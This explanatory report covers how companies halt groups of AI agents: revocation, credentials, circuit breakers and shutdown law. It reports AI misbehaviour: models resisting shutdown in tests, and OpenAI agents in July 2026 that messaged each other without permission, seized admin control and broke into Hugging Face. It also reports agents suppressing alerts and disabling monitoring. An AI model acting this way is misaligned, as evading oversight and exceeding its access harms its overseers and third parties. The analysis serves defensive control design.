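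Revoking authority stops every agent only if the revocation also reaches those outside the company. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) points out that companies usually administer revocation within their own systems. If the distributor's orchestrator authorised a freight agent, which then authorised the carrier's booking agent, revoking authority only within the distributor's systems would disable the freight agent, but the carrier's agent would keep booking lorries.

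An agent may keep its authority even after a revocation notice has been received. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a network with eight gateways, the programs that check an agent's authority before letting it use a tool. Two receivers collected revocation notices, and each passed them on to four gateways. The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver confirmed and stored the notice, but its four gateways never received it and allowed all 112 calls that reached them, out of 225 in total. The same thing happened in all 30 rounds on each of two installations.

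About half the calls got through because of how the researchers divided them between the gateways, so that share doesn't predict how often revocation fails in practice. The useful finding is that the sender had confirmation from both receivers and no sign that anything was wrong.

### Credentials that expire by themselves

Short-lived credentials help because they expire even if a stop order doesn't reach the agent. An agent has to keep renewing its credential, and the company stops it by refusing to renew.

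Sixty sub-agents that each act six times a minute take 360 actions a minute. If the company has just renewed their one-hour credentials, they could take 21,600 more actions before the last credential expires. With two-minute credentials, they could take 720. If the renewals are spread evenly, the expected number is about half in each case. The table also estimates how many of these actions would be irreversible, using the 0.8% of tool calls that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's sample, and compares what happens if the service that issues the credentials fails for ten minutes.

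| For 60 sub-agents | One-hour credentials | Two-minute credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Most actions before every credential expires | 21,600 | 720 |
| Irreversible actions among them | About 173 | About 6 |
| Renewals an hour | 60 | 1,800 |
| Sub-agents that lose their authority in a ten-minute failure | About 10 | All 60 |

So a short lifetime makes the whole group depend on one service. Ten minutes without sales would cost the distributor about $1,400 of its $200,000 daily margin, which is a small price for avoiding 167 irreversible actions. A failure that lasted all day could cost the full $200,000. It could also interrupt jobs halfway, leaving goods that someone has ordered but nobody has arranged to collect.

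Running several copies of the service that issues credentials is safer than letting systems accept expired credentials while it is down. Accepting them would bring back the long delay, possibly when the manager most needs the agents to stop, since whatever broke the service may also have disrupted the agents. Khan made the same choice for his gate, which allows no actions when the agents' tools can't reach it. He then tested a version with three copies. When he shut down the leading copy, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still refused an action that the first had released. This was a single trial of a gate, so it is only indirect evidence about credential services.

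The distributor could give credentials different lifetimes, such as two minutes for those that spend money or send messages and an hour for those that only read stock data. A brief failure would then stop purchases, but the agents could still read stock data.

### Sparing work that someone else authorised

Stopping everything below the orchestrator can also stop too much. One of the distributor's 12 standing agents plans deliveries of incoming stock for the purchasing orchestrator. It also plans deliveries to hospitals, under a separate grant from the warehouse manager. If the stop order removes all of the agent's authority, hospitals lose deliveries that nobody meant to cancel.

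In *VERA*, when the company withdraws a link, an agent loses its authority only if every route to it from an authorising person ran through that link. Software lists the agents reachable from an authorising person before the withdrawal, repeats the search without the link, and revokes any agent missing from the second list. The delivery agent keeps its authority because the warehouse manager's route to it is intact.

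Shared agents of this kind seem to be common, appearing in 13 of the 25 LangGraph set-ups that Liu, Yu and Jiang ran. In 200 random networks, at least 63.5% of the withdrawals that cut off everything below a link disabled agents that should have kept their authority, however the researchers chose the links. The random networks are stress tests, and real companies' networks may be simpler.

The rule can fail if two people withdraw their authority at the same time and the software handles each request separately. Suppose the purchasing manager and the warehouse manager both withdraw authority from the delivery agent. As the software processes each withdrawal, it finds that the agent still has the other manager's authority, so the agent keeps working although nobody authorises it any more. The software has to remove both links before it checks which agents still have authority.

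Even if the agent is kept, its unfinished jobs need a separate decision. If it was arranging to collect gloves for the purchasing orchestrator, Zhu and Wang would let it finish only if the warehouse manager's current authority independently covers that job. The ledger has to record the change of authority in a single step, and the change can't expand the job. If the job needed both managers' authority from the start, losing either one ends it.

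Leaving an agent running makes sense when only the grant is at fault. If the delivery agent has been reading the same corrupted stock data, it may send lorries to the wrong hospitals no matter who authorised it. The manager therefore needs to be able to stop an agent outright as well as withdraw a single grant. When she can't tell which problem she has, stopping the agent is usually safer for the company, but it could delay ventilators that a hospital is waiting for, so someone should be ready to take over the agent's urgent deliveries by hand.

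### Proving that the agents have stopped

An hour after the stop, the chief executive asks the manager whether the agents have stopped. Zhu and Wang's procedure allows three answers.

| Verdict | What the evidence shows | At the distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Every system that could act now refuses the old authority and has accounted for what it accepted earlier | The bank, the website, the carrier and every supplier have confirmed this |
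| Not stopped | At least one job, credential or message can still take effect | The glove supplier can still turn its reservation into a shipment |
| Cannot tell | Nobody knows of anything live, but some evidence is missing or contradictory | The carrier hasn't answered |

A report that something is still active takes priority over a missing reply. If the glove supplier reports a live reservation and the carrier doesn't respond, the verdict is "not stopped". A missing reply never counts as "stopped", however long the manager waits.

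To reach a verdict of "stopped", the company first fixes a list of every system through which the old authority could have an effect. Each system has to block the old authority and then list what it had accepted before the block. The company also has to account for messages between systems, because the distributor's ordering system could correctly show nothing left to send and the supplier's records nothing received while an order is in transit. Zhu and Wang give every such message its own number and match the sender's list against the receiver's. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because one lost message and one unexpected one would cancel out.

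Even after a verdict of "stopped", orders that suppliers had irrevocably accepted before the block still stand, and agents may still be running under someone else's authority. The verdict also covers only the systems on the list, so it is of little use if the company left one off.

Liu, Yu and Zhang add a more direct check. Their monitor requires a receipt from every gateway and also watches for a fixed period to see whether anything still happens. It checks the systems where changes would appear, because a faulty gateway's own reports are unreliable. For the distributor, it would read the bank statement and the suppliers' order lists. In one of their tests, an agent could choose each next step after the revocation. When every gateway enforced the revocation, all 31 of the agent's further calls were denied, but it made 344 calls and 145 changes when some gateways never received the revocation.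 The length of the period matters, because a check that ended at midnight would miss the two o'clock reorder.

Zhu and Wang's software gave the expected result in all 17 of their test cases, and a separate checking program rejected 44 records that they had deliberately altered. But they wrote the cases themselves and involved no real bank or supplier. Few outside companies are likely to supply evidence in this form, so most stops would probably end with "cannot tell" for at least one company. The manager would still know which companies to telephone and could start with the one whose lorry leaves soonest.

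### A stop that doesn't need the agents' help

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, and researchers disagree about what this shows. In tests of 13 models discussed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Grok 4 avoided shutdown 67% of the time after the instruction was clarified, but only 2% of the time when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. The paper argues that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The research group Palisade also saw some resistance when it tested a robot in December 2025, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (September 2026) tested a small model in artificial scenarios and warns that choosing to stay on doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive. It also mentions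 research on models that act to preserve another model, which matters more in a group.

The distributor can design its stop without settling this dispute. The supplier receives another order whether an agent resists the stop, misreads it or runs in a thread that the software can't interrupt. No essential step should therefore depend on an agent doing as it is told, whether a person or an automatic rule triggers the stop. The engineers can check each step by asking whether it would still work if every agent ignored it. Telling the orchestrator to shut down its sub-agents would not, but refusing their orders at the gate would, provided that no agent can change or bypass the gate.

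The order of the steps matters too.

1. Close the gate to the group's actions. This is one change on the company's own system, and it applies from the next action onwards.
2. Stop issuing and renewing credentials, and withdraw the old generation. If the engineers ended the agents' processes before this, software that restarts failed agents could bring them back with new credentials.
3. Tell the bank, the suppliers and the carrier to refuse the old authority, beginning with whatever is closest to its commit point.
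4. Remove the timers and queued jobs, save a copy of what each agent was doing, and end the processes.
5. Collect confirmations until there is a verdict for each outside company.

Ending the processes can wait until the fourth step because the agents can do little harm once the gate is closed and their credentials are expiring. The delay also gives the engineers time to ask the agents for a list of half-finished jobs. An agent's list may be the only place that shows the gloves were ordered but a lorry was not yet booked, though the staff should check it against the suppliers' records before relying on it.

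## Automatic halts: when circuit breakers help and when they do harm

The distributor's five-step stop begins only when somebody decides to use it. If the stock data become corrupted at two in the morning, it may be hours before anyone does. Even in the daytime, 60 sub-agents each placing a $5,000 order every minute would use up the $600,000 daily budget in two minutes, and the purchasing manager might need longer than that to work out what was wrong. The budget caps the loss, but it doesn't stop the orders until it is used up.

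A circuit breaker can stop it sooner by automatically halting or slowing the agents when a measured quantity crosses a limit. (The name also refers to an unrelated way of training a model to break off harmful output.) Stock markets and trading firms have the longest experience with such rules, and one firm that lacked them ran into trouble in 2012.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the exchanges. The software split each customer's order into smaller ones, much as an orchestrator splits a job. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's findings, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The old code on that server could no longer detect when an order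 was complete, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes, the software turned 212 customer orders into four million trades.

Senior staff at Knight saw unusual positions building up as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring screen raised no alarms, didn't show which limits applied, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed the $2 million limit within the first second.

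Knight also had no procedure for halting the software, so its engineers tried to repair it while it was trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then developed the same fault. Knight would have lost much less money if they had disconnected the software before looking for the cause.

Knight had an automatic shutdown, but only for certain strategies in one of its trading groups. The controls the SEC said it lacked included a comparison of the orders leaving the software with those entering it. The distributor could likewise compare the orders its sub-agents place with the jobs its orchestrator gives out. According to the SEC, Knight paid a $12 million penalty and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

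### Designing the halt and the restart

Anyone designing a circuit breaker has to choose what to measure, where to set the limit, how much to halt, what state to leave things in, and how to restart. The table compares the rule that halted US share trading in March 2020 with one the distributor might use. The details of the US rule come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges, the brokers' self-regulatory body and advisers from trading firms.

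| | US share trading | The distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity watched | The S&P 500 share index, every second | Money that all the agents together commit in ten minutes |
| Limit | 7% below the previous day's close | Four times the usual amount for that hour |
| Scope | All shares and share options | Every agent that can buy |
| Safe state | No trades, though some exchanges still accept and cancel orders | No new orders, but booked deliveries go ahead |
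| Restart | Auctions begin after 15 minutes | A person restarts the agents after finding the cause |

Agent groups need different restart rules from markets. A timer works for a market because traders can use a 15-minute halt to read the news and reconsider. Agents that resume after 15 minutes with the same corrupted stock data will make the same mistakes. No agent should be able to restart the group, for the same reason that no agent should be able to change the stop controls.

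Work also piles up during a halt. If the distributor released every held order at once, the burst could trip the breaker again. The exchanges deal with this by holding an auction for each share to match the waiting orders at a single price. The distributor could check held orders against current stock and release them gradually. Circuit breakers in software let a few trial requests through before restoring full service. Similarly, the manager might restart five sub-agents with a small budget and watch them for half an hour before restarting the rest.

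### What to measure across a group

No single quantity covers every fault.

| Trigger | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | A burst of buying | Harm that costs nothing at first, such as a deletion |
| Actions a minute | Loops and repeated retries | One very large mistake |
| Number of agents | An orchestrator that keeps starting sub-agents | Existing agents that all make the same error |
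| Refused requests | Agents trying to exceed their permissions | Harmful acts within their permissions |
| Unexpected messages between agents | Agents working together in a way nobody planned | Influence through shared files or prices |

Refused requests make a useful trigger because the normal number should be low. Anthropic's automated check on coding agents, for example, stops letting an agent work unattended after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Messages are harder to judge because an agent may have a good reason to contact another for the first time.

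Limits on each agent can miss a fault that affects all of them. Suppose each of the 60 sub-agents places an average of one order every ten minutes, at random times. Each will place two or more orders in about a quarter of ten-minute periods, so a breaker set to trip at two would trip too often to be useful. If corrupted data made every sub-agent place two, no individual count would look odd, but the group's total would rise from its average of 60 to 120. That is nearly eight standard deviations above the average and would almost never happen by chance.

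In practice the group's total varies more than this, because a flu outbreak would make all the sub-agents buy more at once. A distributor that watches only the total can also miss a fault that moves orders from gloves to masks without changing the total. So it could also measure how alike the orders are, for example by tracking the share that goes to one product or supplier. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend testing the whole system, because agents that are safe individually don't necessarily make a safe group.

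### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the breaker checks the agents' spending once a minute, and each check during normal operation has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. With 1,440 checks a day, the distributor can expect about 1.4 needless halts a day (1,440 × 0.001). Five independent triggers with the same false-alarm rate would cause about seven. If each restart took an hour, the 1.44 daily halts from a single trigger would cost $12,000 in margin, or 6% of the total.

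If the agents develop a serious fault once every 100 days, there will be 144 false alarms for each real one. Someone who has restarted the agents after 144 false alarms will probably restart them after the next alarm without checking for a fault.

The distributor could wait for two high readings in a row before halting the agents. A real fault would then run for an extra minute, but needless halts would happen only about once every two years if false readings were independent. They are not independent when a busy Monday morning keeps readings high for more than a minute. If half of false readings are followed by another, waiting for the second prevents only half of the needless halts. Checking every ten minutes would also reduce needless halts, but 60 sub-agents that each act six times a minute could take 3,600 actions between checks.

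### Slowing or restricting the agents first

A cheaper response makes false alarms more tolerable. Suppose a real fault would cost $250,000 before a person stepped in, and a 15-minute halt costs about $2,100 in margin. If one alarm in 145 is real, halting at every alarm prevents about $1,700 of damage per alarm on average, less than the halt costs. If the breaker instead holds only orders above $1,000 for 15 minutes, the hold might cost $300 and prevent $200,000 of the damage from a real fault. That would prevent about $1,400 of damage per alarm on average, so the hold is worthwhile even though nearly every alarm is false.

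The distributor could halve the agents' speed when spending reaches twice the usual rate. At three times the usual rate it could hold large orders and refuse to start new sub-agents, and at five times it could halt all buying. A sudden jump in spending should trigger the full halt immediately, because a fault as fast as Knight's would do most of its damage before the breaker got through the earlier steps.

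If a circuit breaker counts only completed orders, the spending it measures falls as soon as it slows the agents. The breaker then lifts the restriction, and the fault returns. It should therefore count all the orders that agents try to place, including those it holds back.

### When halting halfway is dangerous

A halt can itself do harm if it interrupts a job. If a sub-agent is moving a hospital's ventilator order to a faster supplier, and the breaker trips after it cancels the old order but before it places the new one, the hospital has no ventilators on the way. A halt may also leave a lorry carrying refrigerated medicine at a warehouse with nobody assigned to unload it.

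The safe state, in which the work can wait without getting worse, therefore depends on the job. For glove orders it means buying nothing, but for a cold store it means holding the temperature steady. Knight couldn't reach a safe state just by stopping its software, because it still held billions of dollars of shares whose prices could change.

One answer is to divide each job into stages, each ending at a point where the job can safely wait. The sub-agent would place the new ventilator order before cancelling the old one, so a halt in between might leave the hospital with two orders but never with none. When the breaker trips, no new job starts, and jobs already under way finish their current stage.

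This gives a faulty agent a little more time to do damage. For the few stages where an interruption could hurt someone, the company could have ordinary software finish the job from a short list of permitted steps, without consulting the agent. If the steps need judgement, a person has to be available to take over, so an automatic halt at two in the morning is harder to justify for deliveries than for purchasing. Reid and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints so that agents can return to their last good state, but this restores only what the agents had recorded and doesn't recall a lorry that has already left.

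### The US halts of March 2020

US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. The current rule pauses trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close, pauses it again at 13%, and ends trading for the day at 20%. During the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, the 7% limit halted trading four times, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020.

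The exchanges' software halted more than 9,000 shares and funds promptly on each day. But the Chicago exchange for S&P 500 futures didn't receive the automatic signal. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and manually halted trading about a minute later. In those minutes, traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts. The distributor would have the same kind of delay if its breaker halted the buying agents but somebody had to telephone the carrier.

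The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. Prices moved less violently after the reopening auctions, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. However, the group was judging a mechanism that its own members run, and nobody can observe how the same four days would have gone without halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a statistical comparison to estimate the effect and found that prices became more volatile just after trading resumed, but that investors bought more of the hardest-hit shares. On balance, it concludes that the halts helped.

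The exchanges took decades to settle on a limit. The original rule halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, which was 12% in 1988. By October 1997, share prices had risen so much that even a higher limit of 350 points was a fall of only about 4.5%, and the rule halted a market that was working fairly normally. When trading resumed, prices fell to the second limit within half an hour, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges then raised the first limit to 10%. In May 2010, prices fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt, so the exchanges lowered the limit to 7%.

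The distributor therefore has good reason to set limits relative to normal activity and review them as the business grows. A limit of $50,000 in ten minutes might be sensible this year but cause a halt every morning three years from now.

### China's four days and the magnet effect

China introduced its own market-wide breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall in the main index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed after less than half an hour. The authorities suspended the rule from 8 January. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the process by which trading settles on a price.

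Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which investors who expect a halt rush to sell before it begins and so trigger it. China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, which would have made this worse, because anyone still holding shares after the first halt had reason to fear being unable to sell for the rest of the day. The two US limits of 1997 were also close together, and the MWCB Working Group reports a similar suspicion about them.

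Research on the effect is divided. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) built a model in which price swings and trading increase sharply near the limit, making a halt more likely, and found support for it in market data. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a related effect, the pull of price ceilings on individual shares. It found that this pull grew six-fold on one measure as the whole market came within 3% of a halt, but the study used only a small group of shares.

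Other evidence suggests that the limits do not attract prices. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) studied 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as prices approached the limit. In the US, the index fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching the 7% limit. On the four days with halts, it fell further after trading resumed but never reached the 13% limit. The MWCB Working Group took this as evidence that neither limit was attracting prices, though it drew no conclusion about the 20% limit. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, also reports evidence against the magnet effect in a press release about its own study of the March 2020 halts.

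The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noticed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the limit in March 2020. This is weak evidence, because the falls that reach the limit will tend to be the steepest ones anyway. The studies also cover different rules. Investors have little reason to rush to trade before a pause of a few minutes, but a strong reason if they might lose the rest of the day, so both sides could be right about the cases they examined.

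Agents might produce the same pattern without panicking. If a sub-agent's task is to secure 2,000 cartons today and it can see that the group is close to a halt, ordering immediately is a sensible way to finish the task. If sixty sub-agents did this, they would trip the breaker. Reid and colleagues would hide the trigger conditions so that agents can't exploit them. Clapham found the same slowdown whether or not the exchange disclosed its limits, so in markets secrecy may matter less than expected. Staff should still see the limits on their screens, which Knight's staff did not.

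*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that a breaker has milder side effects if it responds to how violently prices move instead of how far they have fallen. The distributor could similarly watch for abrupt changes in the agents' spending, which would also avoid halting them just because a busy day had brought the total close to its limit.

### Proposals for groups of AI agents

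Reid and colleagues propose different controls depending on who runs the agents. Within one organisation, they recommend a cap on sub-agents like the distributor's, and limits on agents' resource use and how often they may call other software. Each agent would also shut itself down after a set time.

Where agents from several organisations share a marketplace or a resource, the proposals are closer to a stock market's rules. The operator would monitor the agents as a group, slow them when their combined use crosses one threshold, and pause them all at a higher one. It could also watch for many buying agents switching to the same seller at once. For example, a small price cut might attract every agent, the seller would then raise its price, and all the agents would move on to the next seller. A compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction would dampen this cycle.

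These are design proposals, and Reid and colleagues report no trial of such a breaker. As evidence of the underlying problem, they cite GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which several language models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery. In most rounds the models quickly used it up, although a sustainable strategy was available. This supports measuring the group's total use, but it doesn't show where to set the limit or whether a halt would have left enough fish.

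The distributor can test its breaker before relying on it. Replaying 90 days of ordinary activity would give about 130,000 one-minute readings, of which roughly 130 would cross the limit at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The engineers could then feed corrupted stock data to a copy of the whole system, with no connection to real suppliers, and record how much the agents try to spend before the breaker trips. Reid and colleagues also recommend injecting delayed replies and failed sub-agents. Either could leave the breaker without a reading, in which case it should restrict the agents until the readings return. The tests should also cover the restart, as the US exchanges' quarterly tests do. The Working Group wants the firms designated for testing to show at least once a year that they can handle both the halt and the resumption of trading.

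## How OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026, and what the law requires

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks communicated with each other without permission, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

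OpenAI took weeks to stop the agents, even though it ran them on its own systems and had security staff on call and monitoring software in place. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. METR didn't examine the company's response, so the history of its decisions also relies on OpenAI's account.

| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI mentions no halt |
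| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff let the evaluation run |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Opened an incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | They had rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses they knew about | Resumed the cybersecurity tests |
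| 19 July | Another alert, at 12.03 UTC | Began stopping the evaluation at 17.37 |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the break-in | Blocked the evaluation, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 message stores |
| 23 July | | Reported that all work using the main model's family had shut down |
| 25 July | | Ended all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
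| 29 July | One more checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family | Shut it down |

### Twenty-two days, then ten

The alert of 27 June came 22 days before the alert that led to a lasting halt. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, because METR traces the break-in to test runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July. A halt in June would have helped only if the tests had stayed off until somebody understood what the agents were doing.

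The restart on 7 July therefore looks like the more harmful decision. The staff resumed the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service, and the break-in began four days later.

Another ten days passed between the first stops on 19 July and the last on 29 July. Staff spent part of that time widening the order. They first stopped one evaluation, then cut off network access, and only on 25 July decided to give up the main model altogether. They did not find the last checkpoint until six days after they had reported the whole family shut down. OpenAI says this checkpoint received little traffic and mentions no harm from it.

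### Detection, judgement, authority and reach

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, when the two companies found they were investigating the same stolen credentials. OpenAI had been monitoring its models' written reasoning mainly where staff used them for coding, and had paid less attention to research tests.

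On 27 June, by contrast, OpenAI detected the problem but misjudged it. The responders traced the alert to the right evaluation and even to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain why. The alert was probably easier to dismiss than the same alert from a purchasing agent would have been, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. But OpenAI hadn't meant these agents to exchange messages at all, and that alone was a reason to stop the run.

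It is harder to tell who had the authority to keep the tests off. One team saw the message board in May, and responders saw it again in June, but OpenAI says that in early July its existence was not apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response. The people who knew about it seem not to have been the ones who could have acted on it. OpenAI has since said it will set out who decides to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests this was unclear before.

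The stop on 19 July covered only an evaluation, and the same models remained available for other work. That day, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access in a separate test. OpenAI then had to find every saved version of the main model and of related models that somebody might be running. Zhu and Wang's procedure for proving that agents have stopped begins with a complete list of the places where they could still act. The discovery on 29 July shows that OpenAI's list was incomplete on 23 July.

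Nobody tried to use a kill switch on 27 June, so a faster one would have made no difference. The distributor could make the same mistake by spending its whole safety budget on the gate and the credentials and never telling the engineer on night duty that she may close the gate without asking permission.

### What OpenAI changed

Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors flag something, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops, and during that time agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. A similar rule would have required a pause by about one o'clock.

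OpenAI is now writing escalation rules for warning signs that include unauthorised coordination between agents. It is also building tools that can halt every evaluation of a given type across the company, and software that ends an evaluation if nobody responds to the alert. Several of these measures were still under development when OpenAI described them in August.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company concluded this after studying the incident, and a monitor usually does better on a case its designers already know. OpenAI also does not report a false alarm rate. If the monitors flagged harmless research several times a day, the 30-minute rule would interrupt a lot of work, and tired responders might be quick to dismiss alerts as false.

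The rule also depends on the alerts arriving. In a lawsuit described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, points out that OpenAI also reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

The distributor could adopt a version of the rule cheaply, since thirty minutes without purchasing costs it about $4,200 in margin. The person on call could close the gate alone, and would have to if she couldn't explain the alert within half an hour. Reopening it would require a second person and a written account of the cause, because OpenAI did more damage by restarting on 7 July than by being slow to stop.

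### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress. The sponsors argue in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that nothing currently requires developers of powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. They add that the Department of Commerce had to use an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models.

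The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to outsiders, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The distributor would have no duties under the bill, because it rents a model and doesn't offer it to anyone else. The model's developer probably would, so an order against the developer could stop the distributor's agents too.

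Companies under the bill would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. In writing the detailed rules, the Department of Homeland Security would have to consider a graduated set of measures:

1. Slow the system, or reduce its users' access or its computing power.
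2. Disable or restrict one of its capabilities.
3. Suspend it.
4. Shut it down.

The department would also have to consider moving work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The bill only requires it to consider these measures, so the final rules could be cruder.

The department could issue an emergency order once it determined, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. Other kinds require no harm, such as a system interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, the last could include many ordinary mistakes by agents. The main restraint is that the order must be proportionate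 to the incident.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance by audit or inspection. That check is sensible, given that OpenAI's staff reported a complete shutdown on 23 July and found an exception on 29 July. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

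Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. After 25 days at the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue test would owe a year's revenue from the system.

The bill may not apply to an incident like the one in July. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI never offered the main model to customers. Anadolu Agency noted this when the bill appeared, although the sponsors say the bill addresses the problems the incident caused. But a lawyer could argue that the test was no longer structured once agents were inside another company's computers, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment.

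If the bill did apply to tests, its reporting duty might have achieved more than its shutdown power, because OpenAI could already stop its agents but no outsider knew there was anything to stop. If the events of about 26 May had counted as a covered incident, a report would have been due by about 10 June.

### The case against a government stop order

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could act quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. The July incident supports his doubt, because the break-in was over before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. He also expects companies to do the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, and warns that American developers would carry a burden that Chinese ones don't.

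Thierer worries most about abuse, because a power to switch off an information technology could threaten free speech. Similar concerns helped defeat a proposal for an "internet kill switch" in 2010. The bill requires a report to Congress on each order and allows court review. But a company would have to obey an order before challenging it, which would be useful in a real emergency but dangerous if an official made one up.

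These objections apply mainly to the government's power to give orders. Congress could require companies to maintain a working shutdown mechanism without letting an official decide when to use it. That would make the danger of abuse much smaller, though the objection about creating a false baseline would still apply.

The sponsors had most or all of the bill's text before they could have known about the incident, although Reason also reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to that single incident. The copy Lieu published carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure.

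The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

California is trying to apply older laws to the July tests. On 16 November it sued OpenAI, alleging unfair business practices and the creation of a public nuisance, and asked a court to order changes to how the company works. California alleges that OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

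### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not apply yet. Overseers must be able to notice unexpected behaviour, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

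Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU rules therefore cover judgement and authority as well as shutdown, which is the main subject of the American bill. Companies that break the EU rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

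These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products regulated by other EU safety laws.

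Ordering gloves isn't on the list, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the distributor's purchasing agents. It would apply if the company used agents to screen job applicants in the EU. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market, though not tests under real-world conditions. The drafters probably didn't consider whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world one when the agents attack a real company.

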